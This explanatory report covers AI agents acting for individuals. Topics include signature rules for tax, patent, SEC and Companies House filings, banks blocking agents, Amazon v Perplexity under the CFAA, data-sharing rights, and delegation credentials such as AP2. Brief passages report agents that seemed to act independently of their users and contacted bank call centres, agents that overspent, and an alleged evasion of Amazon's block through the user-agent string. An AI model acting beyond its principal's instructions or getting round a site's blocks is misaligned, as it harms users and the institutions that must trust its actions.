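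Agents can do extensive preparatory work without causing this problem. Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026) carries the summary of an article by Matthew Brown, a defendant in a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brown represented himself for most of the case and used a network of AI models and specialised agents for research, drafting and preparing to question witnesses. The court still ruled against him on part of the SEC's claim that he was liable. One case cannot show whether the agents helped, and Brown does not claim that they can replace a lawyer.

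The companies that make these tools may also be liable for practising law without a licence. In *Nippon Life v OpenAI*, a federal court in Illinois must consider whether OpenAI did this when its chatbot helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Kalish points out that Nippon Life, the insurer, is relying on a law written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has another that bans companies from providing legal services. In *Reynoso*, the court found that the bankruptcy website had practised law unlawfully. A similar ruling against OpenAI might lead companies to stop their agents from drafting court papers, even for people willing to sign them.

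### Patent filings

The US patent office has addressed AI tools more directly than the courts or the IRS. Under its 2024 guidance, an AI tool may draft a document, fill in the office's forms and upload files, but it may not sign anything, either as itself or for a person. Signers must insert their own signatures and cannot have anyone else, even a secretary, type them. Applicants generally do not have to disclose that they used AI.

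The patent office's signature rule is stricter than Rule 5. If a patent lawyer checks every word of an application, approves it and tells her AI agent to add her name, the filing still breaks the rule. The office says the rule ensures that people oversee what it receives. The office would struggle to detect a breach, though, because an electronic signature can be as simple as a name typed between two slashes.

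The USPTO also allows only people to hold accounts, so an AI tool cannot open one, and a lawyer cannot register it as support staff. The guidance does allow people to use AI tools with the office's systems, so a user can apparently let an agent upload files while she is logged in. She is then responsible for keeping it away from files she has no right to see. If the agent searches the databases too heavily, the office can cut off her access without notice.

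Signing also commits the lawyer to the same kind of inquiry that Rule 11 requires. The guidance states that "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry". An agent could take minutes to compile 400 documents for the list of earlier inventions that an applicant sends to a patent examiner, but the person who signs the list must have reviewed each document and removed those that are clearly irrelevant. A false statement can lead to prosecution, and the office can strike a carelessly filed paper or end the proceedings.

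The guidance describes existing rules and doesn't have the force of law. Its instruction to disclose some AI contributions to an invention is out of date, because it relied on separate guidance that the office withdrew in November 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), the office now treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment and will not question who the inventor was unless an application names an AI system. That change doesn't affect who may sign.

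The USPTO has also tightened its checks on people. Its *Updated Legal Framework for Patent Electronic System* (2025) requires every user of its patent filing system to register and describes a two-step login. Users can verify their identity through ID.me, a private service, or by mailing a form (USPTO). Since 20 July 2026, applicants based outside the United States have needed a registered patent practitioner, who must sign their papers (USPTO's *US counsel rule*). The reasons given in the final rule include false certifications and fraud (govinfo). An AI agent can still write a foreign applicant's application, but a practitioner whom the office can discipline must now vouch for it.

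### Securities filings

Companies with publicly traded shares file their reports through the SEC's EDGAR system. People filing for the same company used to share a set of access codes, so the SEC could not easily tell which of them had made a filing. Since September 2025, a new arrangement called EDGAR Next has required each person who files to have an individual login with multi-factor authentication. A company normally appoints at least two people to manage its account and decide who else may use it.

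A company can also delegate filing to another organisation, such as a law firm or a specialist filing agent. The delegate needs its own EDGAR account with named people, and cannot pass the permission to a third organisation. This lets the SEC trace a filing from the company to the delegate and then to an individual.

EDGAR Next also has an official channel for software. A company's program can submit filings using two digital tokens, a company token that lasts up to a year and an individual user token that lasts 30 days. An AI agent could use this channel without posing as a human user, though a person would have to log in every month to renew the user token. The renewal identifies a responsible person but does not show that she has read any of that month's filings.

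For a company's main reports, other rules fill that gap. The chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that they have reviewed an annual or quarterly report. A wilfully false certification about the company's finances can carry up to 20 years in prison. Signers must also sign a separate document before or at the time of filing, and the company keeps that document for five years. An agent can assemble and send the report, but both executives must first certify it at their own legal risk.

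### Company filings in the UK

Companies House, the UK's company register, long accepted information without checking who had sent it. In 2013 a businessman named Kevin Brewer set out to show how weak the checks were by registering a company and listing Vince Cable, then the government's business secretary, as a director without his knowledge. In 2018 a court ordered Brewer to pay more than £12,000 in the first prosecution of its kind. The authorities could find him easily because he had publicised what he had done, which a real fraudster would not do.

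Since 18 November 2025, new company directors have had to verify their identity. Existing directors must do so by a date that depends on their company's yearly filing. The requirement also covers people with significant control, such as anyone who owns more than a quarter of the shares. A director can use the government's online service, which usually compares a photograph of her face with her passport or another identity document. She can also use an authorised corporate service provider, a firm, often of accountants or lawyers, that a UK supervisor oversees under the money-laundering rules.

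If Ruth ran a small British company, she would have to do the face check herself. She would then receive a personal code, which her agent could type into later forms. To file online, the agent would also need the company's six-character authentication code, which Companies House treats as equivalent to an officer's signature. Both codes could easily be in a folder the agent can read. In that case, Companies House could confirm that Ruth is a real person, but not that she knew about a particular filing.

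Companies House planned the next stage of the reforms for November 2026 at the earliest. Anyone who delivers documents will then need a verified identity, and firms that file for other companies will have to register as authorised providers. The rules are written for individuals and firms, so an AI agent could deliver documents only as a tool of one or the other. The agent's maker could apply to become an authorised provider only if it came under anti-money-laundering supervision.

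It is a crime to send Companies House false or misleading information without a reasonable excuse, and someone who does it knowingly can go to prison for up to two years. The first offence would cover a director whose agent carelessly listed the wrong shareholders in a filing. She might argue that trusting the agent was a reasonable excuse. That would be more convincing if she had checked the filing and the error was hard to spot than if she had given the agent her codes and not checked what it filed.

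### Is a signature on an unread filing worth anything?

Suppose Ruth opens her finished return, scrolls to the end and types her PIN within ten seconds. The return is no more accurate than before, and one could fairly object that the rule has only made her declare, untruthfully, that she examined it. The patent office's ban on letting an agent type an approved signature looks even more like a formality, since a lawyer who reads a paper and delegates the typing has been more careful than one who types her own name without reading it.

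A signature can be useful even if it does not improve the filing, because it establishes in advance who is responsible for the filing. If the IRS finds the missing $340, it does not have to work out which model made the mistake or whether Ruth's instruction was clear. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge could impose a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm without deciding how the chatbot worked. The possibility of a penalty also gives future signers a reason to read a filing before signing it.

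This reply is strongest for professionals, such as a patent lawyer who signs papers every week, knows the penalties and could lose her licence. Ruth signs one return a year and may not know what a complete one looks like. Holding her responsible gives the IRS someone to pursue, but it puts little pressure on the maker, which could fix the same error for all its customers. A signature achieves even less if the signer is a front man with no money. Identity checks can show that he exists, but not that he controls the company.

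The rule for paid human preparers is a better model than requiring more clicks from Ruth, which would not solve the problem. Paid preparers sign the return alongside the taxpayer and face penalties of their own. If the makers of tax agents had to do the same, Ruth would still answer for the facts she supplied, and the maker would answer for how its product handled them. Makers would probably charge more or refuse complicated returns, but they have the power to correct the software and would have a reason to do so.

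Showing Ruth a list of the documents the agent used before she signs would also help, since she could notice that her savings bank wasn't on it. The five totals on Form 8879 would not help her find the missing interest, because few people know their income to within $340.

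## Can an institution refuse to deal with a customer's AI agent?

A US bank or shop can usually refuse to deal with a customer's AI agent, even if the customer has told the agent to act for her. Customers have a disputed right to share their account data, but no federal law requires a bank to let an AI agent log in or move money. Stopping an agent that ignores the refusal is harder. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win an anti-hacking claim against the maker of a shopping agent that worked through customers' own browsers.

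Public offices have less freedom than private companies to refuse an AI agent, because a taxpayer can't file her return with a different office. They can still decide who may log in and sign, as the US patent office does.

Suppose Ruth keeps $5,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1% interest, and she tells her agent to move it to an account that pays 4%. She would earn about $200 a year instead of $5. If her bank blocks the agent, she can still make the transfer herself, but many people never get round to it.

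### What the banks did in October 2026

The table draws on reports by Albu and Mills, and on a notice that Wells Fargo sent its customers.

| Bank | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said it would block AI agents from client accounts until it had built its own protective tools | "Rogue agents" that could number in the thousands |
| Citi | Barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but allowed read-only access through certain data-sharing providers | Protecting customers' accounts and information |
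| Bank of America | Limited agents' access to deposits | Unsettled liability, and customers who cannot trace money an agent has moved |
| Morgan Stanley | Began blocking outside agents from its platforms | No public reason, though Mills's sources point to security |
| Wells Fargo | Reserved the right to restrict or block certain AI tools from 24 November | None in its notice |

*Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) lists Wells Fargo among the banks that have restricted or blocked agents, but Wells Fargo's notice only gives the bank the power to do so. The brokerage Charles Schwab stops outside agents from moving money. PYMNTS reports that Schwab was blocking Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week.

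Most banks allow read-only access or are moving toward it. Treating it differently from payment access is sensible, because a program that can't send payments can't empty a customer's account, though it could still leak their transactions.

Mills's sources also described agents that contacted banks' call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Some banks are planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access after a serious incident. The size of the problem is hard to judge, because the sources were anonymous and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But a bank that often can't tell an agent from its customer has good reason to act before it suffers large losses.

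Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins. He told Daly that banks are right to limit agents until the agents carry digital credentials that a bank can verify. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu.

### The commercial motive

The restrictions also protect a cheap source of money for the banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, 16% of their liabilities. In a report that Albu describes, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimated that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. He warned that AI assistants could automatically move households' spare cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%.

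The $47 billion is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that the banks would have to pay interest on every dollar. Customers need some of that money for next week's bills, and many will not use an agent. But even a tenth of that cost would give the banks a reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that the banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits.

The concern is only partly selfish, since banks use these deposits to fund loans. If thousands of agents moved their users' money on the same day because another bank had raised its rate, a bank could run short of cash.

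JPMorgan is building its own service, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare money automatically. This doesn't prove that the security concerns are false, because a bank can supervise its own software more easily than outside software. A better test would be whether the banks eventually let agents move money between accounts a customer has already shown she owns. A thief would gain little from such transfers, but they would cost the banks the most in lost deposits.

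### Terms of service and anti-hacking law

A bank can enforce its refusal through its contract with the customer. If the terms forbid Ruth from sharing her login, she breaks them by giving it to an agent, and the bank could suspend her online access or close her account. But the agent's maker never agreed to those terms.

A bank or shop could sue the agent's maker under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress originally passed in 1984 to deal with hacking. A business can sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computer without authorisation and obtains information, if its losses reach $5,000 within a year.

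The leading case on customers who share their logins is *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook ordered it to stop by letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, treated its access after that letter as unauthorised even though users had shared their logins willingly.

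The judges compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can ban him from the building even if his friend gave him permission to open the box. On that reasoning, Ruth can permit an agent to use her account, but her bank can still refuse to let the agent's maker access its computers.

### Amazon v Perplexity

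In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Milan Smith's appeal opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Assistant shops on Amazon by taking screenshots of the browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

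Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to label the Assistant in its "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a visitor's software to a website. The label would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon did block it at one point, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get round the block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) presents the missing label as the immediate cause of the lawsuit, which Amazon filed in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

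In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She had earlier indicated that the decision was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit to intervene, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it for the duration of the appeal.

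The two sides disagreed about who was visiting the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking Apple has visited the store. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, whereas Safari does not decide where to click.

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction against Perplexity. Smith reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and that the Assistant is only a tool. The US Supreme Court has held that access means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers communicated with the user's computer and never directly with Amazon's, so on this evidence the user, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.

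*Power Ventures* did not settle the point, because that court assumed the company had accessed Facebook's computers and mainly discussed whether it had permission. Perplexity relied on *Meta v BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that copied what users saw on Facebook. Smith thought this was not a perfect match either, since the extension collected data passively and the Assistant appeared to do more.

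The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts interpret any real ambiguity in favour of the defendant. Smith also worried that if Perplexity were breaking in, its users could be guilty of helping it. He doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with a browser assistant.

He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but Amazon's customers had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

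In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy welcomed the result. He had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to this technology. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, describing Perplexity's tool as "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has lost its temporary ban, but the case has returned to the district court, where it could still win with better evidence.

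### Is the customer's permission enough?

In the August ruling, the judges decided that the customer was the one using the website, and Amazon had already given its customers accounts. They therefore avoided the question of whether a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Power Ventures* still applies when a company itself enters a website.

The outcome may therefore depend on where the software runs, even though Ruth might not notice the difference. If her agent works in a browser on her laptop, as Comet does, her bank would probably lose a CFAA claim against the agent's maker. If the maker's servers log in to the bank directly with her password, the maker looks more like Power Ventures, and the bank's claim would be much stronger once it had told the maker to stop.

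Even when an agent runs on a customer's laptop, a court could find that its maker is the one accessing the institution's servers. Smith left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. An agent that works for hours after one short instruction would raise that question, because the maker's model would be making nearly all the decisions.

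Ruth herself probably wouldn't violate the CFAA by breaking her bank's rule against agents. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), a police officer used his work login to search a database for a private purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database even though his reason was improper. Ruth's position would be weaker if the bank had closed her account and her agent had found a way back in.

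The ruling does not limit a website's other powers. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and he did not rule on whether Perplexity could face other claims over what the Assistant does. A bank could argue, for example, that an agent's maker had wrongly encouraged customers to break their contracts. The ruling also does not require websites to make themselves usable by agents, so a bank could ask for a fingerprint before every transfer. It binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit's states, and a court in New York could disagree.

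Treating the agent as a tool helps Ruth use it without her bank's consent, but it would also prevent her from getting a refund under Regulation E if the agent overpaid. Smith limited his reasoning to computer access, so a court in a payments case would not have to follow it.

### The right to share account data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, is the closest thing American customers have to a right to use outside software with their bank. It requires a bank to give consumers their transaction data and other account information on request, subject to CFPB rules (CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* sets out the duty). The Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, so a bank might have to answer a request from someone Ruth had chosen.

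According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the CFPB completed a rule in October 2024 that would have required banks, starting in April 2026, to share data, generally without charge, with companies that customers had authorised. A federal court in Kentucky has stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its powers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the appeal is on hold while the CFPB revises the rule, and that some states are considering their own rules.

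In August 2025, the CFPB asked the public who should count as a "representative" and whether banks should be able to charge for access (*Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, 2025). A year later it sent a new proposal to the White House for review, one of the last steps before publication, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Bloom Credit (2026), a company with a business interest in data sharing, reported that the proposal was still under review in October.

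An AI agent almost certainly can't be a "representative" itself, because it isn't a legal person. Its maker could be one, depending on how the CFPB reads the word. Under a broad reading, any company that Ruth authorised would qualify. Under a narrower reading, a representative should perhaps owe her a duty of loyalty, because the other two parties in the list, legal agents and trustees, both owe one. A maker whose terms deny any such duty would then have no right to her data.

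If the agent is only Ruth's tool, she could argue that she is making the request herself and doesn't need a representative. The bank could reply that it already satisfies her right to the data by letting her download her statements from its website, so it doesn't have to let the agent log in.

Even on the broad reading, section 1033 would not make a bank carry out an agent's instructions. The 2024 rule did require banks to share the data another company would need to start a payment from the account, but it also let them refuse access on reasonable security grounds.

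The European Union has already gone further. A bank there can refuse a payment initiation service licensed under PSD2 only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. An AI company with the right licence could use this route, but Ruth's laptop program could not do so on its own.

A US customer with a disability may have another argument. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires banks to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers. If Ruth could not see the bank's website and relied on an agent to use it, she could ask the bank for an exception to its ban. The bank might offer telephone banking instead.

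### When a bank must accept a power of attorney

US law sometimes requires a bank to deal with a customer's human agent. Banks used to reject many powers of attorney because they feared fraud, and sometimes because the document was not on the bank's own form. If the customer had lost the capacity to sign a new one, her family might have to ask a court to appoint a guardian just to pay her bills.

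More than half the states have adopted some version of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), which deals with this problem. It applies to documents that the principal has acknowledged, usually before a notary. Suppose Ruth's nephew brings such a document to her bank. Under New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, the bank has seven business days to accept it or ask for one of three things:

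- A certification, in which the nephew confirms facts about his authority under penalty of perjury
- An English translation, if the document is in another language
- A lawyer's opinion on a legal point, such as whether the document covers selling shares

Once the bank has what it asked for, it has five more business days to accept the power of attorney. Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) bars the bank from insisting on its own form instead. The uniform act also protects a bank that accepts the document in good faith. If the document later proves to be void, the bank can still rely on it as long as it didn't know.

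A bank may refuse if it genuinely believes that the document is invalid or that the nephew lacks authority for what he wants to do. It may also refuse a transaction that it would not have to carry out for Ruth herself. Idaho Statutes' *Liability for refusal to accept an acknowledged power of attorney* also allows refusal if someone has reported to the local adult protective services office that the nephew may be abusing Ruth. If a bank refuses without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the other side's legal costs.

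None of this helps an AI agent, because the uniform act defines an agent as a person, and its definition of "person" covers human beings and organisations but not software. The exclusion has a practical basis, since a program can't offer the two assurances that the nephew does. The certification is useful because he could go to prison for lying in it, and he also owes Ruth duties that she can enforce in court.

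The agent's maker is a company, so Ruth could in principle name it in a power of attorney. The bank might then have to accept the company's authority. But the company would owe her the duties of a legal agent, and few software makers would take those on for $20 a month. The bank could also meet its obligation by dealing with the company's staff, since it can accept the company's authority without giving the company's software a login.

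### What a duty to accept AI agents would require

A law modelled on the power of attorney rules would need something to replace each of the safeguards that a human agent provides.

| Safeguard | Human agent with a power of attorney | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of authority | A document that Ruth has acknowledged before a notary | A standard credential that names Ruth, the software and its limits |
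| Someone to vouch for it | The agent, under penalty of perjury | The maker or another company that a court can punish |
| Time to check | Seven business days, then five more | A full check when Ruth registers the agent, then automatic checks within seconds |
| Protection for the bank | It can rely on the document in good faith | It can rely on the credential until Ruth cancels it |
| Reasons to refuse | Doubts about authority, suspected abuse | The same, and signs that someone has hijacked the software |
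| Penalty for refusing wrongly | A court order and legal costs | A regulator's order or fine |

The penalty would have to differ because Ruth is unlikely to sue over $195 a year in lost interest, even if she could recover her legal costs. A regulator could act for thousands of customers at once. It could also check whether a bank that blocked outside agents on security grounds held its own assistant to the same standard.

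Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays for mistakes. They could apply the duty only to agents whose makers accept liability and carry insurance, but that would exclude agents from many small developers and agents that users build for themselves.

A general duty to accept agents would be premature while banks have no common way to recognise an agent or check its limits. Forcing banks to accept any program that presented a customer's password would remove a protection without replacing it. The duty could reasonably start with read-only access and then extend to transfers between accounts that the bank has confirmed belong to the same customer. The bank would need to confirm this because a thief could open an account in Ruth's name elsewhere. Payments to new recipients could be added later, or allowed only after Ruth had approved the name and the amount.

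## How can an AI agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

An AI agent can prove whom it acts for and what it may do by presenting a delegation credential, which states what its principal allows and carries her digital signature. A bank's computer can check the signature and the limits before any money moves, but a valid credential doesn't show whether the agent understood the principal. Most designs build on login and payment technology that already works for people, but AI agents have no common standard yet.

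### A credential for one electricity bill

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers called keys. Ruth's phone keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A successful check shows the bank that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. To know that the holder is Ruth, the bank must already have linked the public key to her, for example by registering her phone when she opened her account.

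Her program has its own pair of keys, so the bank can tell its signature from hers. Suppose her $120 electricity bill is due on Friday 18 December. Her credential might look like this:

| Field | What Ruth's credential contains | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Her customer number | To know whose account it is |
| Agent | A code derived from the program's public key | To reject any other program |
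| Institution | Her own bank | To stop anyone using the credential elsewhere |
| Permitted action | One payment of up to $120 to her electricity company's account | To compare with the payment request |
| Fresh approval | Required for any other payee or amount | To know when to ask Ruth |
| Passing it on | Not allowed | To reject requests from a second agent |
| Dates | 14 to 18 December | To reject late requests |
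| Cancellation | An address where the bank can check whether she has cancelled | To catch a change of mind |
| Signature | Made with the private key on her phone | To show that she approved all of the above |

Most of these fields come from *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal to extend passkeys to AI agents. A passkey replaces a password with a private key that the user unlocks with her fingerprint or face. Ruth could sign the credential with an ordinary passkey, so she wouldn't need a new phone. But a normal passkey prompt names only the website making the request, so another screen would have to show her the terms accurately.

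The payment would then go as follows:

1. The program reads the bill and drafts the credential.
2. Ruth checks the payee, amount and dates on her phone and signs with her fingerprint.
3. The program sends the credential to the bank, which replies with a random number it has never used before.
4. The program signs a payment request that includes the random number, the payment details and a hash of the credential. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original text.
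5. The bank checks both signatures, the random number, the dates and the limits. It also checks that Ruth hasn't cancelled the credential and that the program hasn't already used it.
6. The bank pays the bill and logs the credential, the signed request, the result of each check and the time.

The random number stops a thief from resending a recorded request. Under *Agent Authenticator*, each request also carries a counter that must go up each time, so a repeated counter value would suggest that someone had copied the program's key. The request also shows whether a human approved this specific action or the agent is acting within limits set earlier. A bank could require a human to approve each large payment.

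If the program tried to send $3,000 to a company with a similar name, the request would fail because both the payee and the amount were wrong. A thief who copied the credential couldn't use it without the program's private key. A thief who took over Ruth's laptop could use that key, but only to pay her electricity bill, whereas a thief who stole her password could empty her account.

The log would also help settle who bears a loss. If a bank accepted this credential and then paid out $3,000, it could not easily argue that Ruth had given the program the means to send that much, or that it couldn't have known her limit. But if a payment passed every check, Ruth would find it hard to claim it was unauthorised.

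Checking for cancellation is less reliable than the other checks. A signature remains mathematically valid after Ruth cancels the credential, so the bank has to look up the credential's current status or keep a recent list of cancelled ones. Suppose the bank accepts a list up to an hour old and downloaded its latest copy at 9.30. If Ruth cancels at 10.00, the program could still make the payment until 10.30. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) would allow a stored list for small payments to known payees but require a live check for new payees and large amounts. A short expiry date also limits how long a cancelled credential can be used.

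### Adding delegation to existing logins

Ruth's bank can recognise her key because she registered it there. To use the same agent at many institutions, she would need a system they all trust. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets Ruth give one online service limited access to another, so her calendar can read her flight bookings without her airline password. OpenID Connect adds a signed token that identifies the user to a website.

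Their design uses three tokens:

- A user token identifies Ruth, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent token identifies her program and can describe what it is able to do.
- A delegation token, which Ruth signs, contains hashes of the other two tokens along with the program's limits and an expiry date.

The agent token can prevent mistakes that permissions alone would not. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a medical portal. The portal gives the agent access to everything a doctor can see, including a video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it hasn't used all the available information. If the token had told the portal about this limitation, the portal could have prompted a human to review the video.

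*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent that logs in with Ruth's password is impersonating her. With delegation, the access token names both Ruth and the agent, so the bank can record which of them acted.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that she delegates only once, to a single service. Developers who apply it to agents without changes often defeat the purpose of delegation by letting the agent reuse the person's own token or giving it a permanent key with very broad access.

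Someone also has to turn Ruth's instruction into limits that a computer can check. South and colleagues think plain language is useful for expressing limits but too imprecise to enforce them. They suggest that an AI model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews. Ruth might write "Move my savings to a better account, but nothing risky." The model could propose a limit of $5,000 and a list of insured banks. Ruth might notice that these rules allow accounts with a withdrawal penalty, and add a rule to exclude them.

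Ordinary software would then enforce the rules, so a confused or hijacked model couldn't bypass them. Rules about resources, such as which accounts the agent can access, are easier to write than rules about open-ended tasks, such as finding a good deal. The agent could ask Ruth about anything the rules don't cover, though not so often that she stops reading the requests.

### Credentials without a central provider

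OpenID Connect normally depends on a central provider, which may be able to see where people use their tokens. Verifiable credentials are an alternative standard from the web standards body W3C. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles: an issuer signs a statement about someone, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. A government could issue Ruth a credential containing her name and address, which she could show to a bank she had never used.

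Holders can identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, which they create from their own public keys instead of getting them from a company. This suits software that starts up and shuts down quickly on many platforms. But anyone can create such an identifier, so it proves only that the agent controls a key. The bank would still need a signed statement from Ruth and a reason to believe the signature is hers.

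Verifiable credentials can also protect privacy. A shop selling wine could learn that Ruth is old enough to buy it without seeing her date of birth. However, South and colleagues warn that a system based only on verifiable credentials would have to recreate the well-tested software OpenID Connect already has for renewing and cancelling tokens. They expect most practical systems to combine the two, for instance by placing a detailed credential inside an ordinary login token.

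Ramil and colleagues would also link an agent's identity to the model it runs on. Their scheme combines a hash of the model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, a cryptographic key and a time-limited delegation from a human. It is meant to detect when someone registers a respectable agent and then secretly replaces its model. This would be hard to apply to Ruth's program. If its maker runs the model on private servers, neither she nor her bank can calculate the hash. The maker may also update the model every few weeks, and the bank would have to decide each time whether a change in behaviour was an upgrade or an attack.

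### When one agent uses another

Ruth's program might ask a specialised payment agent to pay the bill. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would bar an agent from passing on more permission than it has. If Ruth's program may spend $120, it could let the payment agent spend at most $120. The bank would have to check each delegation in the chain back to Ruth.

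According to *AI Identity* (April 2026), no standard ready for everyday use lets every institution along a chain do this. Until one exists, Ruth's safest choice is to forbid her program from passing on its permission, as her credential for the electricity bill does.

Cancelling a permission in a chain is also complicated. Suppose Ruth and her nephew both authorise the same agent to pay the bills for a house they share. If Ruth cancels her permission, the agent should lose access to her account but not to his. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, that cancels one link at a time, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent permission remains valid.

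The same survey describes a way to avoid giving the agent any reusable login. An intermediary holds the login, checks whether each request fits the user's permission, and carries it out. A hijacked agent then has no login to leak. But an attacker who broke into the intermediary could reach the accounts of everyone who used it.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The best-documented payment design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. It has also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance to keep it independent of any one platform, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

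AP2 calls its signed permissions "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the firms that handle the payment. If Ruth is present, she can approve the final basket and the payment herself. Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy things while she is away.

Suppose she wants a particular phone for no more than $400 and is willing to wait for a sale. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would work like this:

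1. Her agent drafts two "open" mandates. One names the phone and the shops it may use, and the other sets a maximum of $400 and names her credit card.
2. A secure screen shows her these limits, and she approves them. Ordinary code must run this screen, not an AI model.
3. The agent later finds the phone for $389, and the shop signs a statement of the item and price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase. Both contain a hash of the shop's statement, so nobody can attach them to a different basket.
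5. The firm that supplies her card details checks the payment against her limits, and the shop checks the item.
6. The shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

If the agent picked a $450 offer, the payment check would fail. The check could prevent the overspending in the phone-buying study that Gilbert + Tobin described, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying $399 for a phone that another shop was selling for $300.

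Under AP2, Ruth can sign with her own key, or the company that provides her agent can sign with its key after showing her the terms. The second option is more convenient, but the company's signature proves only that the company reported her consent. If she later accuses the company of misleading her, its own signature is weak evidence against her.

The mandates and receipts are meant to show what each party saw and approved. AP2 leaves it to others to decide who should bear a loss. A card network could write rules based on this evidence, but adopting AP2 doesn't by itself give a shop any legal protection.

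Mastercard has contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how the companies involved pass a user's permission to one another, while Verifiable Intent gives them a common form of proof. Verifiable Intent can show the shop and the card issuer different parts of the same permission, so neither sees more of Ruth's information than it needs.

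### Other payment systems and current use

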